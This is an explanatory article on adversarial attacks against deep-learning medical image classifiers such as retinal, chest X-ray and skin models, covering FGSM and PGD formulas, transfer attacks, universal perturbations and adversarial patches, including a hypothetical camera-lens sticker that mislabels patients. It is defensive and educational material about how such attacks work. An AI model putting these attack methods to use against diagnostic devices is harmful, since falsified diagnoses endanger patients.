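# Adversarial Brittleness in AI Systems That Read Medical Images, and Its Mitigation by Adversarial Training and Human Review

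## What is a visual diagnostic device, and what does it mean for one to be brittle?

A visual diagnostic device is software that takes a medical image, such as a retinal photograph, a mammogram or a CT scan, and returns a statement about disease. Many current devices use deep learning, in which developers fit a neural network to a collection of images whose diagnoses they already know. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The network's rule for separating a diseased retina from a healthy one comes from the fitting process and is not written by a person. On images similar to those in the collection, the network can match specialists.

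A carefully chosen change to an image, too faint for a person to notice, can reverse such a network's answer. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, produced adversarial examples for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin lesions. These kinds of model must also handle unintentional variation from grainy sensors, compressed files and unfamiliar cameras.

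The number of devices in use makes this more than a curiosity. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1995 and June 2026. The agency's radiology panel handled 1,230 of them. The annual rate rose from two before 2016 to about 279 since 2023. (Not all of these devices name a disease. Some only measure structures or clean up images.)

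### From photograph to referral

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors can treat it best when they find it early. IDx-DR, a system from the Iowa company IDx, screens for it in primary care clinics. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe how the system works in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, their report of a trial that IDx funded.

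A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. According to the FDA's decision summary (reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*), a program on the clinic's computer then sends the four images to a server, where an algorithm checks their focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view. If the algorithm rejects the images, the staff member tries again up to three times. If those attempts also fail, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.

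The next step is preprocessing. IDx does not publish its code, but software of this kind commonly crops the black border around the retina, shrinks the image to a fixed size and converts each pixel's brightness to a number between 0 and 1. The image is now a long list of numbers, and any change to them, whatever its source, changes the network's input.

In IDx-DR, several detectors then process the images, each trained on one kind of lesion, such as haemorrhages or fatty deposits. Most of these detectors are convolutional neural networks, which slide small numerical filters across the picture. A separate algorithm combines their outputs into a single result for the patient. Many other models, including those that Finlayson and colleagues built, use one network to compute a score from the pixels. In both designs, the last step is to compare the score with a threshold that the developers set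 in advance. If the threshold is 0.50 and the score is 0.62, the result is positive.

The clinic sees only the outcome of that comparison. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a positive result comes with the instruction "refer to an eye care professional" and a negative one with "rescreen in 12 months". On a scale like the one above, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would lead to the same instruction.

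### Who acts on the result

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what happens between the output and the patient. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) point out in *The clinician-AI interface* that software may put cases in order before a clinician looks at them, or it may interpret images with no clinician involved.

In the most familiar arrangement, software advises a clinician, who also examines the image. The software may mark a suspicious area or, as *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* explains, estimate how malignant a lesion is. For example, in March 2026, the FDA moved optical devices for detecting melanoma from its highest risk class to the middle one and named the group "software-aided adjunctive diagnostic devices" (FDA, 2026). "Adjunctive" means that the output supplements the physician's own assessment.

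Triage software moves images that its algorithm labels positive up the radiologist's reading queue, as *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018, for strokes in which a clot may be blocking a large artery. For software that prioritises lesions, the FDA's *Product Classification* excludes any output beyond triage and notification. The radiologist still reads the images, so the direct effect of a missed case is delay, which can be serious in a stroke.

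Autonomous software issues a result on its own. This category dates from 11 April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR. UPI (2018) reported the agency's statement that this was the first device it had approved to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that no physician reviews the image at the point of care, but that the system only selects people for referral and does not make a final diagnosis. The manufacturer, not the clinician, carries the liability by contract.

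The two possible errors are therefore handled very differently. A false positive sends the patient to an eye specialist, who will probably correct it, while a false negative sends the patient home for a year, during which nobody has to look at the photograph. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, the FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat screening offers another chance to find it. That reasoning is sound if errors are independent from year to year, but weaker if the same cause would produce the same error again.

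IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. Its competitors include products from AEYE Health and Eyenuk, which FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* lists under the same product code.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Suppose that a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The counts below are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
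|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 90 | 45 |
| Software negative | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software labels positive, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 cases that it labels correctly, here 94.5%. Accuracy makes the software look better than it is, because a program that labeled everyone healthy would score 90% without finding any disease.

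Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table's 100 diseased and 900 healthy people form 90,000 such pairs. If the diseased person has the higher score in 87,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

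In a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it. Of the 581 people who received a negative result, 25 had more than mild retinopathy. The observed sensitivity was 87.4% and the observed specificity 89.5%. The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model, which for specificity corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

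### Brittleness and its three causes

A diagnostic model is brittle if a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. A change counts as small if it would give a clinician no reason to revise the diagnosis. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines robustness, the opposite property, as the ability to keep decisions consistent under small perturbations of the input.

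Some reversals are unavoidable in any system with a threshold, because some patients' scores will lie so close to it that a slight change in the photograph moves them across. Clinicians have borderline cases too. Brittleness is a concern when the model changes a diagnosis that was not borderline, which can happen in three ways.

To make a **deliberately chosen perturbation**, someone searches for the change that will do the most damage. The retinal model that Finlayson and colleagues trained classified 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. After an attack that could shift each pixel by at most 2% of the intensity range, it classified none correctly. Its average confidence rose from 90.4% to 100%, so these errors were not borderline cases.

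**Ordinary noise or processing.** Sensors add grain, hands shake and software compresses files. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests models against noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out patches, and reports the average separately from the results under attack. An adversarial change is potent because of its pattern across the pixels, so it may alter pixel values much less than these everyday disturbances do. One chest X-ray test in *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) multiplies every pixel value by 0.3, which lowers a mid-grey of 128 to about 38, a shift of 90 grey levels, compared with about five in the attack on the retinal model.

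The FDA summary reports a good test of how much IDx-DR's results vary in ordinary use. Three operators using two cameras took each of 24 people through the whole procedure ten times. For 23 of them, every usable set of images led to the same result, and for the other person, one result in ten differed. This suggests that retakes and changes of staff rarely alter the result. The test doesn't show how the device handles deliberate perturbations, because none of the operators was trying to find a photograph that would make it fail.

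**Distribution shift** occurs when the images a device reads in use differ systematically from those it was trained on, because the clinic has a different camera or serves different patients. The makers of IDx-DR met this problem when they adopted a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the new camera takes one image per eye instead of two, that its images have less contrast and show less of the retina, and that the makers paired it with an improved version of the software. IDx-DR's original authorisation covers a single camera model.

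The effect of shift can be hard to isolate. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinical trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the trial's novice photographers and less selective recruitment, which changed the images and patients. But in the trial they also compared the software with a stricter standard, stereo photographs covering more than twice the area of retina, which would have lowered the measured sensitivity even if the software had performed as before.

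Researchers disagree about how closely these causes are linked. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that a model that relies on features with no causal tie to the disease will be vulnerable to both attack and distribution shift, so one remedy could address both. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that a feature that a tiny adversarial change can reverse may not be fragile under blur or a change of contrast, so each has to be measured separately. The cautious view is the better starting point, because a model's performance under attack is not, by itself, evidence of how it will perform on a new scanner, or vice versa.

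### Why a good test score leaves the question open

Developers measure a model's accuracy on a test set, which is a collection of images kept out of training. If the test set is representative, the score is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right on typical images. Brittleness concerns how the model performs on images that differ slightly from typical ones.

If *f*(*x*) is the model's diagnosis of image *x* and *y* is the correct diagnosis, clean accuracy is the share of test images for which *f*(*x*) = *y*. Robust accuracy is the share for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every permitted change *δ*, so an image counts as a failure if even one permitted change leads to a wrong diagnosis.

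A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers. If each number may go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, the photograph has 3 to the power of 3,000,000 versions, a number with more than 1.4 million digits. All of these versions look the same to a person, and the test set contains only one. Trying random versions would not help much, because Finlayson and colleagues note that adversarial examples occupy a comparatively small part of the space of possible images. An attack instead uses information about the model to find versions that fail. They also report that adversarial examples do not result from overfitting (memorising the training images) or from stopping the training too early, so a better test score would not rule out the problem.

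Regulation follows the test-set approach. The US rule for retinal diagnostic software in the eCFR requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under anticipated conditions of use, and to measure how results vary with the user and the camera. It also requires a process for managing cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but it includes no test on adversarial examples. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that IDx-DR's overlapping lesion detectors make it more robust to small perturbations. This may be true, but their trial did not include an attack, so its accuracy figures cannot show whether it is.

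Many devices have had limited testing even on typical cases. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined 717 radiology devices with submission documents and found that 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively and 56 (8%) had been tested with a human in the loop.

### The perturbation budget

Researchers define a "small" change by setting a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. Researchers state the budget either as a fraction of the full intensity range or in steps of 1/255.

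The second convention comes from ordinary image files, which store brightness in 8 bits. That gives 256 grey levels, numbered 0 to 255, so a change of 1/255 is one level. *Extending ZACH-ViT* uses budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Finlayson and colleagues use a budget of 0.02, or about five levels.

Scanners often record more than the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. A 12-bit CT scan has 4,096 levels, so 1/255 of the range is about 16 levels, and 8/255 is about 128. A change of that size may be easier to see on a CT scan, because radiologists usually view the scan through a "window" that stretches a narrow band of levels across the whole display. With a window 400 levels wide, a change of 16 levels covers 4% of the range from black to white, or about ten of the 256 shades on an ordinary screen.

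The budget is therefore a proxy for invisibility, and researchers often check informally whether perturbations within it are invisible. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports, based on visual inspection, that chest X-ray perturbations at ε = 0.021 are imperceptible. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) write more cautiously in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that such attacks "may be imperceptible to radiologists".

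## How can a change too small to see reverse a diagnosis?

A diagnostic network computes its score from every pixel in the image. Changing one pixel by a single grey level hardly affects the score, but an image has tens of thousands of pixels or more. If each pixel changes slightly in whichever direction raises the score, the small effects add up to a large one.

### A worked example with a linear score

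This model is imaginary, and its numbers serve only to illustrate the principle. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, in which each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, or inputs. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, where *n* = 150,528

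Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A brighter value counts as evidence of disease where the weight is positive and as evidence against it where the weight is negative. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into a probability of disease. A score of −2.94 gives a probability of 5%, 0 gives 50% and +2.96 gives 95%.

Suppose that a healthy patient's image scores −2.94. An attacker moves each input by 1/255, which is one grey level, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move raises the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. Together they raise it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. The new score is about 2.96, so the probability of disease has gone from 5% to 95%, although no input has changed by more than one level. (Inputs that are already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so the real shift would be somewhat smaller.)

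Now suppose each input moves by the same amount as before, but a coin toss decides the direction. Roughly half of the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical remaining shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, which takes the probability from 5% to 5.1%.

The deliberate shift is larger than the random one by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. To match the effect of a deliberate change of one grey level per input, a typical random pattern would have to change each input by about 388 levels, but an 8-bit file has only 256. Random noise is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples.

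This reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. In general, the score shifts by *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *ε* is the perturbation budget, *m* the average size of a weight and *n* the number of inputs. Goodfellow and his colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside a picture), because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when much stronger signals are present.

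The attack also worked on a real linear model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under attack, the error rate rose to 99%. These images had only 784 pixels, and the attack could change each one by up to a quarter of the intensity range. People could see such a change but could still read the digits easily.

The weights of 0.01 make the imaginary model somewhat too easy to attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that developers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√*n*. Vulnerability then grows with √*n*, rather than with *n* as Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted. For 150,528 inputs, 1/√*n* is about 0.0026. With weights of that size, a one-level attack would raise the probability of disease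 only from 5% to about 19%, but a four-level attack would raise it to about 96%.

The factor of √*n* between deliberate and random changes doesn't depend on the size of the weights. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same square-root relationship for linear models with randomly chosen weights, and reports that such bounds also predict how deep networks respond to noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear models in general.

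### From a linear score to a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the values of the others, so no pixel has a single fixed weight. But for a given image, a program can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change the network's output.

Developers already use this kind of calculation in training. They define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. A confident wrong diagnosis has a high loss. The training software calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is called the gradient, and the software uses it to adjust the parameters and reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the image, which gives one slope per input. If the slope is positive, brightening that input will make the network's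 answer worse.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found adversarial examples for every network and every image they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon in neural networks, though Finlayson and colleagues note that spammers had long been evading filters by rewording their messages.

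Deliberate changes averaging about 6% of the intensity range reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

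Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one, *y* the correct label, *θ* the network's parameters and *L* the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is ∇ₓ*L*, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1. The method ignores the steepness of the slopes because the limit *ε* applies to each input separately. Changing an input with little influence doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attacker may as well move it by the full *ε* too.

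FGSM produces exactly the attack in the worked example for the linear model above, but it is an approximation for a deep network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the loss rises by roughly *ε* times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, which is the deep network's counterpart of *ε* × *m* × *n*. With a budget equivalent to one grey level, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. They also used a budget of 0.1 on a set of small colour photographs, and another network misclassified 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

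### Are networks too linear?

Researchers disagree about why such a crude approximation works. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare "pockets" scattered so densely that almost every image is near one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, as designers favour components that respond in straight lines because these are easy to train.

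*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

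That result rules out the strict version of the explanation. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, in which the formulas differ between regions but are similar enough that the small effects still add up. Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support the looser version, because their straight-line approximation closely predicted the damage they measured.

The number of inputs also appears to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same non-medical pictures to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size, 192 in all. Attacks on larger images generally needed a smaller average change per pixel. For one network that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images fell by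 more than three-quarters between the smallest size and the largest.

It is still unclear why such a small change can reverse a diagnosis. Some theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable if each class of images spreads evenly enough through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy only tiny parts of that space, so the proofs do not settle whether adversarial examples are unavoidable in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks, reasoning that a sharper image should be easier to classify.

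### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. After one large step the slopes may be different, and some of the inputs may have moved the wrong way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as follows:

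*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Here *x*ᵗ is the image after *t* steps and *α* is the step size. The part inside the outer brackets is an FGSM step with *α* in place of *ε*. The projection Π moves any input outside the perturbation budget back to its edge.

Suppose a pixel starts at grey level 100, the budget is five levels and each step is two levels. If the gradient points upwards every time, the pixel moves to 102, 104 and then 106. The last value is six levels from the start, so the projection puts it back to 105. Later steps can still lower it if the gradient changes direction.

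Without the projection, enough small steps would add up to a visible change, and the attack might succeed only by spoiling the picture. The projection also makes results comparable, because researchers can test two models under exactly the same limit. (The name is confusing, as the attack increases the loss. Mathematically, climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

A climb of this kind can stop at a local peak in the loss, short of the highest one. PGD therefore usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) distinguish PGD from an earlier iterative method by this random start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. For each image, the runs ended at many different altered versions with very similar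 losses. Mądry's team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The conjecture is plausible but unproven. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. But PGD may miss an adversarial example that exists, so robust accuracy measured with it is an upper limit, and a stronger attack may produce a lower figure.

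Finlayson and colleagues attacked retinal photographs using PGD with 20 steps. Their attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer. The two are equivalent when a model only separates diseased from healthy, but they differ when a model grades severity or chooses among several diseases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks required only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and that the difference narrowed as image size increased.

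### What an attacker must know and control

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and calculating it exactly requires knowing the network's parameters. An attack is called white-box if the attacker knows the parameters and black-box otherwise.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM or PGD | The network's design and parameters | The digital image, before the software analyses it |
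| Black-box, by queries | How the output changes when the image changes | The digital image, and the chance to submit many test images |
| Black-box, by transfer | Enough about the task to obtain or train a similar model | The digital image |
| Universal perturbation | The parameters or a similar model, and a set of typical images | A point where the same faint pattern can enter every image |
| Patch | The parameters or a similar model, and a set of typical images | Part of the scene or camera, or the digital image |

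Researchers use the white-box case because it comes closest to the worst case, though it may seem unrealistic when a manufacturer keeps its model's parameters secret. A model that withstands only attackers who lack information about it is safe only while that information stays secret, and Finlayson and colleagues expect the designs of most medical classifiers to become public for the sake of transparency.

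Ma and colleagues describe two kinds of black-box attack. In one, the attacker submits slightly different images and estimates the gradient from the changes in the model's output. This is easier if the software returns a precise score. A device such as IDx-DR, which reports no score, gives an attacker much less information per image. In the other, the attacker builds a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it and uses the resulting images against the real model.

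### Transfer between models

The substitute works because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to succeed against another. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this too, and tested how far it went. They divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained a network on one half, and altered separate test images to fool it. They then showed the altered images to two other networks, one with a different design trained on the same half and one with the same design trained on the other half.

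| Share of images misclassified by | Smallest change that fooled the original network | The same change, enlarged to about 10% of the range | Random noise of the enlarged size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a different design, same training images | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Network with the same design, different training images | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

Both networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered images. Compared with that baseline, the smallest change that fooled the original network had only a modest effect on the network trained on different images. Enlarging the change made it far more effective, while random noise of the same size did almost nothing. An attacker without access to the real model can therefore use a larger change, though someone may notice it.

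Goodfellow and colleagues argue that transfer occurs because models learn similar things. Two networks that have learned the same task from similar data will respond to many of the same patterns, so a change that pushes one towards a wrong answer will usually push the other the same way, even if their responses do not match exactly. As evidence, they compared a deep network with a simple linear model and found that, on altered images that both got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this explanation does not account for all of the shared mistakes.

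*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises a related explanation based on nonrobust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on the same disease could well rely on the same nonrobust features.

Medical models may be especially vulnerable to transferred attacks. Finlayson and colleagues observe that nearly all of the most successful published systems adapt one of a few networks that other researchers had already trained on everyday photographs. An attacker could start from the same network. Their own black-box test favoured the attacker because the substitute model had the same architecture as the target. The attack's success is therefore weaker evidence that one would work against a commercial device whose design is unknown.

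Combining several networks gave little protection in a test by Goodfellow and colleagues. They averaged the outputs of 12 networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The combined system misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool all 12 networks, and 87.9% of images altered to fool just one. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that IDx-DR's overlapping lesion detectors make it more robust, but it is not a direct test. Those detectors look for different kinds of lesion, so they may have less in common than 12 versions of the same network.

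### Patterns and patches that work on any image

FGSM and PGD tailor each perturbation to one image. The attacker needs that image in digital form, and must alter it after the camera or scanner produces it and before the software analyses it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern caused networks to misclassify most of the natural images it was added to, and that the same pattern also worked well on other networks. An attacker with such a pattern would not need to see a patient's image in advance.

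A patch is a visible change to a limited area of the image. The attacker can alter that area as much as they like, so the perturbation budget does not apply. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that, when placed on a table, led a classifier to label the scene a toaster with 99% confidence.

A program makes an adversarial patch by adjusting the patch's pixels to raise the average probability of a chosen answer over many images, while varying the patch's position, size and angle. The finished patch works on new images without further adjustment. Finlayson and colleagues made such patches for their three medical models. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real images that each model had classified most confidently. These control patches were far less effective, so the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the picture or add ordinary signs of disease.

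An attacker can also add a patch before the image is taken. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks one to the lens of a retinal camera so that the software labels every patient as diseased. To guard against tampering, the camera can store a digital fingerprint of each image when it takes it. This would expose a later PGD attack, because the altered file would no longer match its fingerprint, but not a patch that was already in front of the camera.

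The lens attack is hypothetical. Finlayson and colleagues inserted their patches digitally, and a real sticker on a lens would probably be out of focus. According to *Adversarial Patch*, its stickers work without prior knowledge of the lighting, camera angle or surroundings. *AdvScene* (2026) treats that robustness as something to measure, because a patch's success can vary with viewpoint, distance and scene. In medical imaging, staff position patients and set exposures in standard ways, which removes some of that variation and makes an attacker's task easier.

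A clinician looking at the photograph would probably notice a patch but could miss a PGD perturbation. Patches are therefore a greater concern for autonomous software, where a result can reach the patient before anyone has examined the image.

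## How badly do diagnostic models fail under attack, and why?

An ordinary diagnostic network gets nearly every image wrong when the attacker knows its parameters. Finlayson and colleagues showed this in 2018 for three diseases. They modelled their networks on the leading published systems of the time, so their results show how that generation of models failed. They did not test any product now on sale.

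### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson and colleagues trained one network to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer, another to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They started each time with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on public collections of medical images.

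The resulting models performed respectably on unaltered images. Their AUROCs were 0.91 for retinopathy, 0.94 for pneumothorax and 0.86 for melanoma, compared with 0.94, 0.90 and 0.91–0.94 for the published systems they imitated. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
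| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| White-box adversarial patch | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Black-box adversarial patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Under white-box PGD, all three networks also had an AUROC of zero, meaning that each network scored every diseased image lower than every healthy one. They still separated the two groups perfectly, but in reverse. A network that had only lost its ability to recognise disease would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The attack can reverse the ranking because it uses each image's correct label and pushes the score away from it.

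The networks' average confidence during this attack was 100%. Even under black-box PGD it stayed between 91% and 93%, about the same as on unaltered images. A clinic that sent only low-confidence results to a specialist would therefore have missed most of these errors.

Accuracy understates the damage done by the control patches. On chest X-rays, pasting in part of a real image lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but it lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.54, barely better than chance. Both figures can be true only if one class makes up most of the test set, because a model can then be right most of the time while hardly telling the classes apart. On skin images, the control patches lowered the AUROC to 0.48, though a patch that shows a real melanoma is arguably evidence of melanoma, which makes the correct answer less clear. The adversarial patches did much more damage, lowering the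 AUROC below 0.005 on every task.

These results do not seem to depend on ResNet-50. The page that accompanies the experiment's code, *adversarial medicine*, reports nearly identical results for Inception, another popular design.

### How small can the change be?

Ma and colleagues attacked networks for the same three diseases, again built from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, and varied the perturbation budget to find the smallest one that worked. They used FGSM, PGD, an older iterative attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is designed to raise the network's score for the best wrong answer above its score for the right one.

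At a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and to 0.4% on skin images. FGSM, which takes only one step, reduced accuracy to 1.2% on retinal photographs, 1.9% on chest X-rays and 30% on skin images. Single-step attacks can therefore make a model look considerably more robust than it is.

On chest X-rays, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% with a perturbation budget of only 0.3/255. The researchers also trained chest models to choose among three or four findings instead of two. Under FGSM at the same budget, accuracy was 16% with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. They concluded that models with more classes are easier to attack. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell as classes were added, from 94% to 84%, but this explains only part of the difference.

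These budgets are hard to compare with those of other studies because the change a budget allows depends on the pixel scale. Some software converts the 256 grey levels to numbers between 0 and 1, and some to numbers between −1 and 1. The second range is twice as wide, so the same budget allows half as large a change. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) states its scale clearly, but the two earlier studies leave some doubt about theirs.

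| Study | Budget | Pixel scale | Equivalent in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | 0.02 | Not stated | About 5 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 2.5 on a −1 to 1 scale |
| Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | Images scaled from −1 to 1, but the scale of the budget not stated | 1 or 0.5 |
| Bortsova and colleagues | 0.02 | −1 to 1 | About 2.5 |

The figure of five grey levels for the 2018 attack therefore depends on an assumption. The true figure may be half as large, which would make the attack more impressive.

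The smallest budgets are also hard to use in practice, because an ordinary 8-bit file cannot store a change of 0.3 of a grey level. If a pixel started at a whole level, saving the file would round it back to that level. An attacker would have to change the pixel values after the software had opened the file. But one whole grey level is at least as large as the 1/255 budget on either reading, so an attacker who could only alter files would probably do nearly as well.

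### Are medical models easier to attack than others?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, but their comparison does not support so firm a conclusion. Other researchers have since repeated the claim as an established finding. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), for example, reports that medical images are "significantly more vulnerable", while *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* credits a more tentative version to Dong and colleagues.

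The researchers compared the medical attacks in the experiment above, which needed less than 1/255, with attacks on ImageNet photographs, which needed more than 8/255. They took the ImageNet figure from an earlier paper by Kurakin and colleagues. The medical attacks were untargeted, whereas the ImageNet attacks were targeted, so the network had to give one particular wrong answer out of a thousand possible classes.

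How much this matters is uncertain. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, which would leave most of the eightfold gap unexplained. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed GoogLeNet's classification of an everyday photograph by altering each pixel by at most about one grey level. The chest X-ray results also suggest that models with more classes are easier to attack. If so, an untargeted attack should be easier on a thousand-class model than on a two-class one, which is the opposite of what Ma and colleagues inferred.

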